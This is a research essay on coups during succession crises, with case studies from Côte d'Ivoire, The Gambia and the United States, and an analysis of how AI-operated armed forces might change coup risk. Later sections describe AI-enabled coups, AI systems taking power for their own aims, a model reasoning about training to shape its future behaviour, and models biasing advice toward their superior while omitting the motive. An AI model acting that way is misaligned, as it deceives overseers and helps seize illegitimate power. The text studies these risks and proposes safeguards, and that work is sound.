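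Mnangagwa was vice-president for almost three years without overthrowing Mugabe, and the army moved eight days after he lost the post. Yearly data would obscure most of this. Zimbabwe still had its second vice-president, Phelekezela Mphoko, when the troops moved, so 2017 would count as a year in which having an heir failed to protect the ruler. To measure how dangerous such dismissals usually are, researchers would need the date of each one, including those that passed quietly, like Mujuru's, and a count of coup attempts in the weeks that followed.

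## What armed forces do when it is unclear who commands them

For a week in November 2017, Robert Mugabe was still president of Zimbabwe while General Chiwenga's troops controlled the capital. Any officer who received an order that week had to decide whose orders counted. Officers face the same choice when two candidates both claim to have won an election, when a defeated ruler won't leave, or when a ruler is unconscious and nobody clearly has the right to command. This uncertainty could be one reason why elections, changes of ruler and a ruler's illness are all associated with coups.

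### Coups as a coordination problem

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains how officers choose a side once a coup has begun. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they joined in a coup. They joined the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. Since the side that most officers join usually wins, each of them had to guess what the others would do. Singh therefore rejects the idea that officers in effect vote for the side they agree with. He also rejects the idea that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the losers usually surrender or flee.

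A small game with invented payoffs illustrates this. Two brigade commanders, A and B, must each obey either the president or a rival. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B obeys the president | B obeys the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys the president | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| A obeys the rival | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both commanders prefer the president, but the worst result for both is to take opposite sides and fight each other. The game has two stable outcomes, with both obeying the president or both obeying the rival, because a commander who switched alone would be worse off.

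Let *q* be the chance, in A's judgment, that B will obey the rival. A should obey the rival too if

4*q* > 6(1 − *q*)

or whenever *q* is above 0.6. Normally *q* is close to zero. Now suppose that the rival's men seize the radio station and announce that the whole army has joined them. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will go along with this, obeying the rival is worth 2.8 and obeying the president only 1.8. B has heard the same broadcast and makes the same calculation. Both obey the rival, although both preferred the president and the announcement was false. Like a public election result, the broadcast works by creating common knowledge.

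Singh therefore advises plotters to say on air that they have already won, and not to dwell on their grievances. He thinks the Soviet plotters of 1991 lost because they failed to convince people that they had won. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who nevertheless persuaded the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plot. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament building.

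The Soviet case is useful evidence because the weaker side won. Singh's statistical evidence is harder to interpret. He finds that coups succeed more often when the plotters can make victory look inevitable, and when their leaders are generals. But the side that looks likely to win often does have more soldiers, and generals command more soldiers than captains, so the view of coups as battles also predicts both results.

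In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) objects that seven of its eight case studies come from Ghana, and he adds cases that fit its theory less well. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied much of central Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers. Army leaders were divided, and some undecided leaders were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and after that nobody important could support it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded their tanks.

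Coordination could still be important in these cases, since every officer also learned from the emperor's order what the others would do. But the cases show that an announcement works only if officers expect one another to accept it, which depends on who makes it and what the army believes. This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can explain almost any result afterwards unless they can say in advance which announcements an army will find convincing.

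Singh's theory is about who wins a coup, and it needs an extra step to explain when plotters attempt one. In an ordinary month, each commander may think there is a 5% chance that the other would obey a rival, so a broadcast has to raise *q* by 55 percentage points. After a disputed election, *q* might already be 45%, and a rise of 15 points would be enough. Plotters would have a better opportunity even if nobody's motives had changed. But a court or a president can also lower *q* with less effort, so confusion about who is in command doesn't always favour a coup.

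### Two presidents in Côte d'Ivoire

On 28 November 2010 Côte d'Ivoire held a presidential runoff between the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, and a former prime minister, Alassane Ouattara. The head of the electoral commission announced on 2 December that Ouattara had won with 54.1% of the vote. That evening the president of the Constitutional Council, Paul Yao N'Dre, declared the announcement void because the commission had missed a three-day deadline. The next day he cancelled the votes of nine northern departments and proclaimed Gbagbo the winner with 51.45%.

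Ivorian leaders had also asked the United Nations to certify the result as part of a peace process. Its envoy, Choi Young-jin, told the UN Security Council's *6437th meeting* (2010) that his staff had examined 20,000 tally sheets and that Ouattara would have won even if the count had allowed for every complaint from Gbagbo's side. Both men took an oath of office on 4 December. Gbagbo cited the constitution, which gave the Constitutional Council the final decision, and Ouattara cited the UN's role under the peace deal, according to the Associated Press (2010).

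VOA News' *Ivory Coast Army Backs Controversial Gbagbo's Re-election* (2010) reports that the army chief, General Philippe Mangou, led a group of senior officers to pledge allegiance to Gbagbo. The game above would predict this. Two contradictory announcements might leave *q* at about 50%, below the 60% needed to change sides, so officers keep obeying the person they already obey.

Gbagbo's position weakened over the next three months. Choi told an interviewer that sanctions were making it hard for Gbagbo to pay his soldiers. UN News' *UN envoy sees signs of ‘beginning of end’ to violent crisis* (2011) quotes his estimate that about 50,000 of the soldiers were moderates who didn't want to fight, while about 5,000 others and the special forces did. Former rebels who had held the north since 2002 then advanced on Abidjan, the largest city, in support of Ouattara. Within hours of the rebels'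 arrival, up to 50,000 members of Gbagbo's forces deserted or changed sides, according to a UN estimate reported in KUNC's *U.N. Helicopter Fires At Ivorian Strongman's Forces* (2011). Mangou took refuge with the South African ambassador and rejoined the army a few days later.

The sudden collapse fits Singh's account well, but the remaining loyalists fought in Abidjan for another week and a half. UN and French forces attacked their heavy weapons, and Ouattara's troops captured Gbagbo on 11 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Côte d’Ivoire Post-Gbagbo* (2011). Superior force decided that part of the crisis. VOA News' *Gbagbo Army Officials Pledge Support to Ouattara* (2011) reports that several of Gbagbo's top officers swore loyalty to Ouattara the next day. N'Dre, who had annulled Ouattara's victory, eventually proclaimed him president.

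Mangou later gave another explanation at the International Criminal Court, which International Justice Monitor's *Philippe Mangou* summarizes. He testified that an army isn't meant to keep in power a president who has lost an election, and that he had advised Gbagbo to resign. His account of his principles calls for some caution, because he was by then Côte d'Ivoire's ambassador to Gabon and had pledged himself to Gbagbo when the result was already in dispute. He also said that his men were demotivated and had run out of ammunition, and a lack of ammunition gives soldiers a good reason to leave whatever they expect their colleagues to do.

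### The Gambian army chief who changed sides

President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded on television, then rejected the result a week later. The army chief, General Ousman Badjie, changed his position even more often.

Barrow said at first that Badjie had promised to support him. By mid-December, Badjie was saying that Jammeh was still his boss, according to Digital Journal. DW's *Gambia army chief backs controversial president* (2017) reports that on 4 January he assured Jammeh of the army's "unflinching loyalty" in a pro-government newspaper. Two weeks later, as troops from Senegal and other countries massed on the border, Badjie told onlookers that he wouldn't involve his men in "a stupid fight", according to Africanews' *We are not going to involve ourselves in any fight* (2017).

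Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January and ordered General Badjie to show his loyalty without delay. *West African military halt Gambia operation, issue Jammeh deadline* (Cocks and Farge, 2017) describes Badjie smiling among the crowds who celebrated in the capital that day. Badjie pledged allegiance to Barrow on 20 January, and Jammeh left the country the next day.

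Badjie's statements followed the balance of power more closely than they followed any legal ruling. Hartmann (2017) argues in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* that the regime accepted defeat only when an invasion by the regional bloc ECOWAS became credible. ECOWAS had assembled 7,000 troops, the Gambian army was small, and Jammeh had no powerful ally.

An invasion threat changes what officers expect of one another, and it also lowers the value of staying loyal, even if everyone does so. In the game above, suppose that two commanders who both obey the president must now fight a much stronger foreign army, which reduces their payoff from 6 to 1. Each should then obey the rival whenever *q* is above 0.2, down from 0.6. So a general who was fairly sure that his colleagues would stay loyal could still change sides.

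Badjie avoided a war, but Barrow removed him and ten other senior officers the following month, according to Sowetan's *Gambia's President Barrow removes heads of army, prisons* (2017). Officers who wait until the outcome is clear may escape punishment, but the winner has little reason to trust them.

### An unconscious president in Washington

On the afternoon of 30 March 1981 John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Vice-President George Bush was on a plane over Texas without a secure voice link. Several members of the cabinet met in the White House Situation Room, where Richard Allen, the national security adviser, recorded their discussion. The Hoover Institution (2001) published extracts from the tapes.

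Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the others that, under the constitution, he was in charge until Bush returned. He then told reporters much the same, and said that the secretary of state came next after the vice-president, when in fact the leaders of the two houses of Congress came before him. He also said that the government had taken no alert measures.

Meanwhile the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had ordered an increase in readiness. Bomber crews on alert were to wait in their planes, which would save about four minutes in an attack. Weinberger said he gave the order because he didn't yet know whether the gunman had acted alone, though a Soviet submarine was also closer to the coast than usual. When Haig objected, Weinberger answered that he held the command authority until Bush arrived, and Haig told him to read the constitution.

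The soldiers didn't have to choose between Haig and Weinberger. An hour after the shooting, Edwin Meese, a senior White House aide at the hospital, had confirmed by phone that Weinberger held the command authority in Bush's absence. Meese asked Haig to reassure other governments. Only Weinberger was giving orders to the Pentagon, where the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stayed at the command centre. Bush reached the White House at about seven that evening, and the two men then had no reason to continue the argument.

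The case is much milder than the African ones, because neither man wanted to take power from Reagan. It was still dangerous, because a foreign government that detected the bomber crews' movements could have heard the secretary of state deny on television that anything had changed.

### The Joint Chiefs' message of January 2021

On 12 January 2021, six days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, told everyone in the armed forces that Joe Biden would become the 46th commander-in-chief on 20 January (*Message to the Joint Force*, 2021). Donald Trump had refused to concede. CBS News (2021) found it notable that the chiefs thought they needed to restate the military's duty.

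In Singh's terms, the message was a well-designed public signal. All eight chiefs signed it, so no service could seem to be holding back, and every officer who read it knew that the others had received it too. But there is no sign that any unit was wavering, so we can't tell whether the message changed what anyone did.

The chiefs also deferred to civilian institutions on who had won. They wrote that the states and the courts had confirmed the result and that Congress had certified it. In The Gambia, by contrast, Badjie pledged loyalty to Jammeh on 4 January and to Barrow on the 20th, though no court or commission had changed its ruling in between.

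If officers come to expect a message like this after every disputed vote, they may take silence as a sign that the generals have doubts. The generals would then have some influence over who becomes president, even if they never wanted it.

### Rules for deciding who commands

A fixed handover time is the simplest protection. Under the Twentieth Amendment to the US constitution, a president's term ends at noon on 20 January, whether or not the president accepts the election result, so officers don't have to judge the vote themselves. The end of Jammeh's term had a similar effect outside The Gambia, because ECOWAS and the African Union had said in advance that they would recognise Barrow from 19 January.

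A date can end one person's right to command without giving it to anyone else. Gbagbo's mandate expired in 2005, but he repeatedly delayed the next election and remained president until it took place in 2010. Fixed dates can also conflict with other rules. Jammeh said the January deadline was "not cast in stone" until the Supreme Court had heard his party's challenge to the result, according to a news report republished by UNHCR (2017).

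Reuters' *Gambia's top court adjourns Jammeh's poll challenge* (2017) reports that the court couldn't hear Jammeh's challenge to the election result because The Gambia relied on foreign judges, and those from Nigeria and Sierra Leone didn't arrive. The chief justice later said that the next regular session would be in May or November. Channels TV reported that a lawyer for Jammeh's party argued that the inauguration had to wait for a ruling. By that argument, a defeated ruler could stay in office for as long as the court couldn't meet. A rule that gives a court the final decision therefore also needs to state who commands the armed forces while the case is pending.

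A court that rules quickly may not settle the matter either. In Côte d'Ivoire, N'Dre ruled within a day of the commission's announcement, and nobody could appeal against his decision. But Gbagbo's allies dominated the Constitutional Council, and the peace deal had given the UN a competing role, so each side could point to a body with the final say. Hartmann notes that the Gambian constitution, by contrast, made the electoral commission the only authority that could declare the result. This left Jammeh with a weaker legal claim than Gbagbo's, but his soldiers still occupied the commission's offices.

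A named order of succession works best when a ruler dies. If Reagan had died in surgery, Bush would have become president immediately, even on a plane with poor communications. Soldiers can still ignore the line of succession, as Togo's army did in 2005 when it installed the dead president's son. Senior officials may also not know it in a crisis, as Haig's mistake shows. The confusion was worse because the United States has separate arrangements for the presidency and for military command. The presidency passes from the vice-president to the leaders of Congress and then to the cabinet, while military orders normally go from the president through the defence secretary. Weinberger could therefore be right about his authority over the armed forces without being next in line for the presidency.

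Incapacity is harder to deal with, because the ruler still holds the office and may recover. Under Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the president can hand power to the vice-president temporarily by signing a letter. Under Section 4, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice-president takes over at once.

Neither procedure was used in 1981. The White House lawyer, Fred Fielding, was preparing a transfer of power, but Reagan was unconscious and couldn't sign a letter. Section 4 was available but required the agreement of the vice-president, Bush, who was hard to reach. *Ignoring Section 4* (Safire, 1983) describes Fielding raising the matter with Haig and Bush's chief of staff while Reagan was still in surgery. Declaring a president unfit can look like an attempt to replace him, so officials had a reason to wait, and they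 expected Bush back within hours.

Section 4 of the 25th Amendment could create a worse problem if the president disagreed. A president who claims to be fit again can demand the powers back in writing. The vice-president and cabinet then have four days to object, after which Congress normally has 21 days to decide. The president resumes power unless two thirds of both houses vote against it. Most legal scholars think the vice-president stays in charge during the first four days, but the wording is not entirely clear, so two people could give orders in that time, each with a plausible legal claim. A general might wait a day to see what other commanders did, but the designers of AI-operated forces would have to decide beforehand whose orders the forces should follow.

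## Whether the same periods would be dangerous if AI operated the forces

No country has armed forces in which AI systems carry out most orders, so nobody can measure when such forces would be most exposed to a coup. Researchers can only infer an answer from human coups and how current AI systems behave.

For now, AI mostly helps people choose targets and plan operations. The US military used it to help plan air attacks on Iran, according to an NBC News report cited in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The Cove, an Australian Army website, discusses commanders who have less than 90 seconds to act on a strike that an AI system has recommended. Published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for judging their decisions.

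According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. US policy requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. But a system can meet both requirements without having any rule for whom to obey when two people claim to be president.

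### Obedient forces and forces with aims of their own

A person might use obedient AI-operated forces to take power, or the AI systems might take power themselves to pursue aims nobody meant them to have.

Most of the literature on coups is about human forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could seize power if AI systems were loyal to one leader, if someone had secretly made them loyal, or if only that group had access to the most capable systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that control of an automated military could fall to a foreign enemy, to people at the companies that built it, or to those already in power.

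Only some of these seizures would count as coups under Powell and Thyne's definition. A minister who turned the forces on the president would be attempting a coup, but a president who used them to shut down parliament would be carrying out a self-coup, which their list leaves out. A seizure by an engineer at a supplier wouldn't count either, because the engineer isn't a member of the state. Automation could therefore reduce the number of recorded coups while illegal seizures of power became more common.

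*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to the person they work for but not designed to follow the law. Unlike a human official, an AI henchman can't be sent to prison, so its main reason to obey the law is to keep its boss out of trouble. The leader of a successful coup usually controls the prosecutors afterwards, so this reason is weakest when a coup looks most likely to work.

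*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that power can become concentrated while AI does exactly what its operators intend, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from this has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Soldiers' refusal to take part is one such means of correcting a coup. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea, where several commanders refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. O'Keefe and colleagues also count civilian workers as a safeguard, because a coup is worth less if people won't work for the new rulers. AI henchmen could replace both the soldiers and the workers.

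AI systems with aims of their own wouldn't need a human plotter to stage a coup, but one could help them. A participant in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the systems to carry it out, and can't easily use other people to control those systems. The plotter might remove the government, and the AI systems might then keep power for themselves.

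### What an election would still reveal

Plotters can learn from a government's bad election result whether other officers will join them and whether civilians will resist. Someone who already controls obedient AI-operated forces doesn't need other officers, but may still worry about civilian resistance.

The table uses invented figures to show how much difference this makes. Each cell is the chance that the forces take part multiplied by the chance that civilians fail to stop the coup.

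| | Ordinary month | After a bad result for the government | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forces | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 2.8 times |
| AI-operated forces that civilians can still defeat | 1 × 0.5 = 50% | 1 × 0.7 = 70% | 1.4 times |
| AI-operated forces that civilians can't defeat | 1 × 1 = 100% | 1 × 1 = 100% | None |

The election matters less with AI-operated forces, but only because ordinary months are so dangerous. In the second row, a plotter has a better chance in a quiet month than human plotters have at their best moment. In the third row, the election result doesn't help a plotter judge the chance of success. Public opinion could still matter after the coup, as long as the new ruler needs civilians to keep the economy running.

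Plotters also act to prevent an election result, as the officers in Guinea-Bissau apparently did. Automation wouldn't remove that motive, and could make it more dangerous in a president who expects to lose. Such a president already has lawful command of the forces, but in a human army still has to find commanders who will stop the count. AI henchmen would stop it on the president's order. Elections might then produce fewer coups by officers and more self-coups.

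### New rulers and changes of access

In Svolik's model, a new ruler is in danger because powerful allies can still threaten a coup. Their threat depends on troops who would follow them. If AI-operated forces obeyed only the ruler from the first day, the allies could never make this threat, and the ruler could be as secure after a week as Stalin was after years of defeating rivals.

The allies would also lose their only way to enforce a bargain over sharing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator who uses a totally loyal force of drones and robots to put down uprisings. On Svolik's account, such a ruler would have little reason to keep promises to anyone. The same power that made an early coup less likely would make the ruler more dangerous to everyone else.

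If several offices each controlled part of the forces, the ruler's allies could still threaten a coup, but their power to do so would depend on access to the command system rather than on loyal regiments. The ruler could weaken them by withdrawing that access. A dismissed officer may still have soldiers who will act for him, as Musharraf did, but an officer who loses access to an AI system may lose the forces immediately. Purges would therefore be safer for the ruler and probably more frequent.

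A change of ruler would also create a problem that human armies have in a much milder form. The new government has to take over many separate permissions, such as the authority to move units, approve targets or change a system's instructions. Suppose that 400 permissions change hands and that each has a 1% chance of staying with the wrong person. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰

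or about 98%. Most such mistakes would be harmless, and an audit would find many of them. But a human unit that received an order from last week's defence minister would probably notice that something was wrong, whereas a system that checks only whether the order comes from an authorised account would not.

This danger depends on how many posts change hands, not on how popular or experienced the new ruler is. It should therefore be about as great when a trusted deputy takes over and replaces the cabinet as when an outsider does. A mid-term reshuffle of the defence ministry could be more dangerous than an election that the incumbent wins.

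### Rewards that machines don't need

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that supporters desert a dying ruler because they expect to lose their rewards. An AI system has no salary, import licence or place in the next government to lose. If it obeyed a healthy ruler, the ruler's illness alone would give it no reason to stop.

The people around the ruler would still have such reasons. Even a heavily automated army needs people to maintain it, pay for it and decide what it is for, though perhaps far fewer of them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's formula for a ruler's advantage over a challenger is *h*(1 − *W*/*S*), where *h* is the ruler's chance of survival and *W*/*S* is the size of the ruling coalition relative to the group it is drawn from. It suggests that a smaller coalition would do little to help a dying ruler. If automation cut *W*/*S* from 0.1 to 0.01, the advantage of a ruler who was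 certain to survive would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. For a ruler with only a 10% chance of survival, it would rise from 0.09 to 0.099, and the remaining supporters would be almost as ready to leave as before.

The danger from disloyal officials would depend on what they controlled. A finance minister with no authority over the forces could do little, but a technical chief who could change the forces' instructions might be more dangerous than any general, because no soldiers would have to agree to take part.

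If AI-operated forces obeyed a particular person rather than whoever lawfully held the office, nobody would have the right to command them after that person died. If the ruler were only incapacitated, a small circle could keep issuing orders in the ruler's name, much as Bouteflika's circle kept him in office. Algeria's generals eventually made him leave, but nobody could do that if only the circle commanded the forces.

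### Telling a system whom to obey

When two people claimed the presidency in Côte d'Ivoire and in The Gambia, officers waited to see who would win. AI-operated forces would need instructions for such a dispute, and any instructions would favour one of the claimants.

If AI-operated forces are instructed to keep obeying the sitting president until a court decides who won, an incumbent who can delay the court has an advantage. If they are instructed to obey whoever the electoral commission declares the winner, the commission becomes the obvious target for pressure. The designers could have the forces stop obeying both claimants, but that would leave the country undefended, and a claimant with a few loyal human soldiers could win. A fixed handover time works better in countries where one body certifies the winner beforehand and everyone accepts its right to do so.

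O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more flexible approach in which AI agents read and apply the law themselves. These agents would be loyal to the people they work for but refuse illegal orders. Older proposals assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code. Current AI systems can reason about ordinary legal texts, so O'Keefe and colleagues think future agents could look up the relevant law, keep track of changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

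This would help most when an order is plainly illegal, such as one to arrest the electoral commission. It would help much less in a case like Côte d'Ivoire's, where the Constitutional Council and the United Nations envoy backed different winners. Lawyers could have defended obeying either man, so the outcome would have depended on how the system weighed the constitution against the peace deal.

Telling an AI system whom it works for can also affect its judgment. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut its investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached a target. The company was on course to narrowly beat the target in some trials and narrowly miss it in others. So and Imas used two sentences in the instructions to tell the model whether it reported to the chief executive,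 the board or an outside auditor. They told all the models to be objective.

When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. That gap was not quite significant at the 5% level, but the gap between the chief executive's models and the other two groups combined was. A follow-up with four models gave a clearer result. Models that reported to the chief executive increased the cuts by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus went to their own boss, but by only 4.2% when it went to another executive.

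The study tested business advice from models that were already old by late 2026, so it can't show how a military system would respond to an illegal order. But it does suggest that naming a system's superior in its instructions can bias its advice towards that person. If commanders asked a system which of two presidents was legitimate, its answer might favour the one it had been told it reported to. In one published trial, the model noted in its private reasoning that a cut would secure the bonus, but left this out of its advice. Officers who read only the advice might not see the bias.

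Forces may also be out of contact when power changes hands. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an autonomous system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. An autonomous submarine out of contact at noon on inauguration day would keep following the previous government's instructions. Human crews have the same problem, but they know that a handover is due and can be careful about an unusual order.

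### One disposition in every unit

Finer's distinction between opportunity and disposition suggests a simple model of the risk of a coup:

risk = opportunity × disposition

If AI systems have no disposition to take power, the risk that they will do so on their own is zero, even if an election multiplies the opportunity by five. This seems to be the best reason to expect AI-operated forces to be safer than human ones in a succession crisis, since they have no unpaid wages, wounded pride or fear of a purge.

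The calculation fails if a human supplies the motive, because an obedient system can seize power for someone else without wanting it. It may not even need to intend harm. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes what a model knows about an action's consequences from how that knowledge affects its choices. A model could correctly explain that closing the roads to parliament would help a coup, yet close them during a long operation because that was the next step in the plan.

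Developers also can't be sure that a disposition is entirely absent. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reviewed tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, for the safety organisation Apollo Research. Without prompting, the model occasionally reasoned that developers might use its answers for further training and that its current behaviour could change what later models did. It sometimes took this into account when deciding how to act.

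This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 wanted power. It appeared to believe that its developers shared the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and then pursue those goals afterwards. A government might therefore test its AI-operated forces and wrongly conclude that they had no disposition to take power.

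Even when it is uncertain whether units would obey an illegal order, it matters whether they all share the same disposition. Suppose a coup needs ten units to take part and each has an 80% chance of obeying. The table shows how the chance that all ten obey depends on the number of separate decisions.

| Who decides for the ten units | Chance that all ten take part |
|---|---|
| Ten commanders who decide independently | 11% |
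| Five different AI systems, each running two units | 33% |
| Two different AI systems, each running five units | 64% |
| One AI system running all ten | 80% |

A plotter who relies on human commanders will probably be refused by at least one of them. If a single AI system operates every unit, one decision about whether to obey applies to all of them. This removes the independent refusals that stop many human coups, even if each unit is no more likely to obey than a human commander would be.

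The example exaggerates the protection that human armies give, because officers' choices aren't independent. Singh's interviews show that officers try to guess what other officers will do, so all ten may go along more than 11% of the time. A single system trained well enough to have less than an 11% chance of obeying an illegal order would be safer than the ten commanders in the example. But the whole country would then depend on that one system and on whether its designers had estimated the chance correctly.

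The same reasoning applies to systems that act on their own aims. Suppose a government runs 1,000 systems, each with a one in a thousand chance of aiming to take power. If the chances are independent, there will be one rogue system on average, and the other 999 can stop it. If the systems are identical, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them aims to take power and a 0.1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of rogue systems is one in both cases, but only the second could end in a takeover by the whole force. An election or a disputed succession would make no difference if none of the identical systems aimed to take power, but could be very dangerous if all of them did.

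### Whether windows stay, disappear or move

The best argument that elections and successions would remain dangerous is that people would still decide whether to use obedient forces, and many of their reasons for doing so arise on particular dates. A defeated president who wants to keep power by force has to act before the inauguration, when he loses command. A minister who expects the next president to prosecute him has the same deadline. A disputed result gives both sides a plausible claim to command the forces, whether soldiers or machines carry out the orders.

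Governments may also have more legal power at these moments. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the courts and the legislature unless governments act to prevent this. One reason is that fast-moving threats could make governments rely more on emergency powers. An emergency declared shortly before an election would give a president more control over the forces when the president had the most to lose.

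The opposite argument is that no period would be more dangerous than another, because a plotter could strike at any time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human. Such a person could overcome any existing political or military authority and wouldn't need to wait for a weak government or a divided army.

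If this is right, no period stands out as more dangerous, because the opportunity for a coup is always there. In the earlier example of a country with a 3% yearly risk of a coup attempt, the yearly risk would rise to about 14% if the monthly risk stayed at the election level of 1.25% all year. A researcher would find no link between elections and coups in that country, even though every month had become as dangerous as an election month.

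Even if the opportunity were constant, coup attempts might not be spread evenly over time. Plotters would still need a reason to act on a particular day, so the timing might depend mainly on disposition rather than opportunity. Attempts could still cluster around elections, when people in power expect to lose it. Access to the forces can also be temporary, and a defence minister who commands them today but may be out of office next month has a reason to act before then.

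The dangerous periods could also move to times that matter little in a human army, such as when a government replaces or retrains the AI system that runs its forces. A single update could change the behaviour of every unit at once, whereas nobody can retrain every officer in an army overnight. The people who prepare or approve the update would briefly have more influence over the forces than any general.

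The AI systems operating the forces could change often. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* quotes OpenAI's statement that its rules for its models' behavior are meant to apply up to three months ahead. If a military system also changed every three months, it would change 20 times between elections held every five years. If each change left the forces exposed for a week, they would be exposed for 20 weeks in total, compared with about 13 weeks for a three-month election window.

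Forethought also argues that developers' choices for today's models will strongly influence later models by default. If so, the successors of a system that reliably refused illegal orders would probably refuse them too, and each replacement would be less dangerous than it looks. But a hidden flaw could also pass from one version to the next, so the most important period might be when a government first set the system's behaviour.

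A government could also choose when to replace a system. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* reports that the company then received a designation ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries, and sued. A government that dislikes one supplier's restrictions can look for another. If it switched just before an election it expected to lose, the change would deserve closer scrutiny than usual.

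The move from human to AI-operated forces might itself be dangerous. In Koga's cases, officers sometimes overthrew a ruler who was about to dismiss them. Automating an army would in effect dismiss much of the officer corps, slowly and with plenty of warning. Officers who opposed the ruler would know they might never command troops again, so they would have a reason to act before the change was complete. The ruler would therefore have a reason to start with the units that protect the capital. None of this has happened yet, but similar motives have caused coups before.

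### Precautions around a count or a handover

A government could freeze changes to command permissions from the start of voting until the new president takes office, so that nobody could give an ally control of the forces while the result was uncertain. The rule is easy to understand, and outsiders could check that it was followed from a record of every change, if someone independent of the government kept the record.

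A freeze on changes to permissions protects the access of whoever already has it, possibly a president who refuses to leave. It could also encourage plotters to make their changes the week before, so independent reviewers should check all permissions just before the freeze begins. If the president died during the freeze, the successor would need command immediately, and the system would have to recognise the successor without anyone's approval.

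Requiring several offices to consent deals better with a president who is the source of the danger. Suppose that each of three offices has a 20% chance of approving an illegal use of the forces at home, and a 95% chance of approving a lawful use in time. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Consent required | Illegal use goes ahead | Lawful use goes ahead in time |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 20% | 95% |
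| Any two of three | 10% | 99% |
| All three | 0.8% | 86% |

Requiring all three offices to agree gives the best protection against a coup, but it would block about one in seven lawful uses. A government might accept that for sending forces into the capital but not for stopping a missile. It could therefore require all three to agree only for operations inside the country, or only for actions against the legislature, the courts and the electoral commission.

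The protection depends on the offices being independent. If the president appoints all three, they may approve or refuse together, and the chance of an illegal use could be close to 20% whichever rule applies. Including an office that the opposition controls, or a judge whom the president can't dismiss, would give more protection than adding a fourth minister.

Replacing a system calls for similar care. A government could avoid non-urgent updates during a count, and replace the system in a few units at a time so that one faulty update couldn't change the whole force. It could also buy from several suppliers, since models from different companies can respond differently to the same situation. In a study by So and Imas, only five of eight models clearly favoured larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at stake and the model reported to the chief executive. However, models from companies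 that train on similar data may share the same faults.

Precautions that last only for an election period make sense if most of the danger falls within it, but they would be a poor choice if AI-operated forces could be misused at any time. In that case, the requirement for consent to domestic operations and the public record of permissions should be permanent. Any freeze on software updates would have to be brief, because unrepaired security flaws could let an outsider take control.

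### Who would enforce the safeguards

Many of these precautions would do little if the systems carried out any order from an authorised account. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should bar AI agents from sensitive government roles unless developers can show that the agents rigorously follow the law. They also considered a ban on government use of AI agents, but were sceptical of it because the agents could improve public services, governments may need AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might adopt AI anyway.

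Their proposal depends on developers being able to build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) separates the legal question of whether an AI agent can bear duties from the technical question of whether developers can make it keep them. A legislature could settle the first by passing a law, but not the second. In the introduction to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), O'Keefe, Winter and 30 other contributors call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

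Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, already contains a rule of this kind. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* points out that the constitution doesn't govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Department of Defense. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the military's models, where a refusal to fire would matter most.

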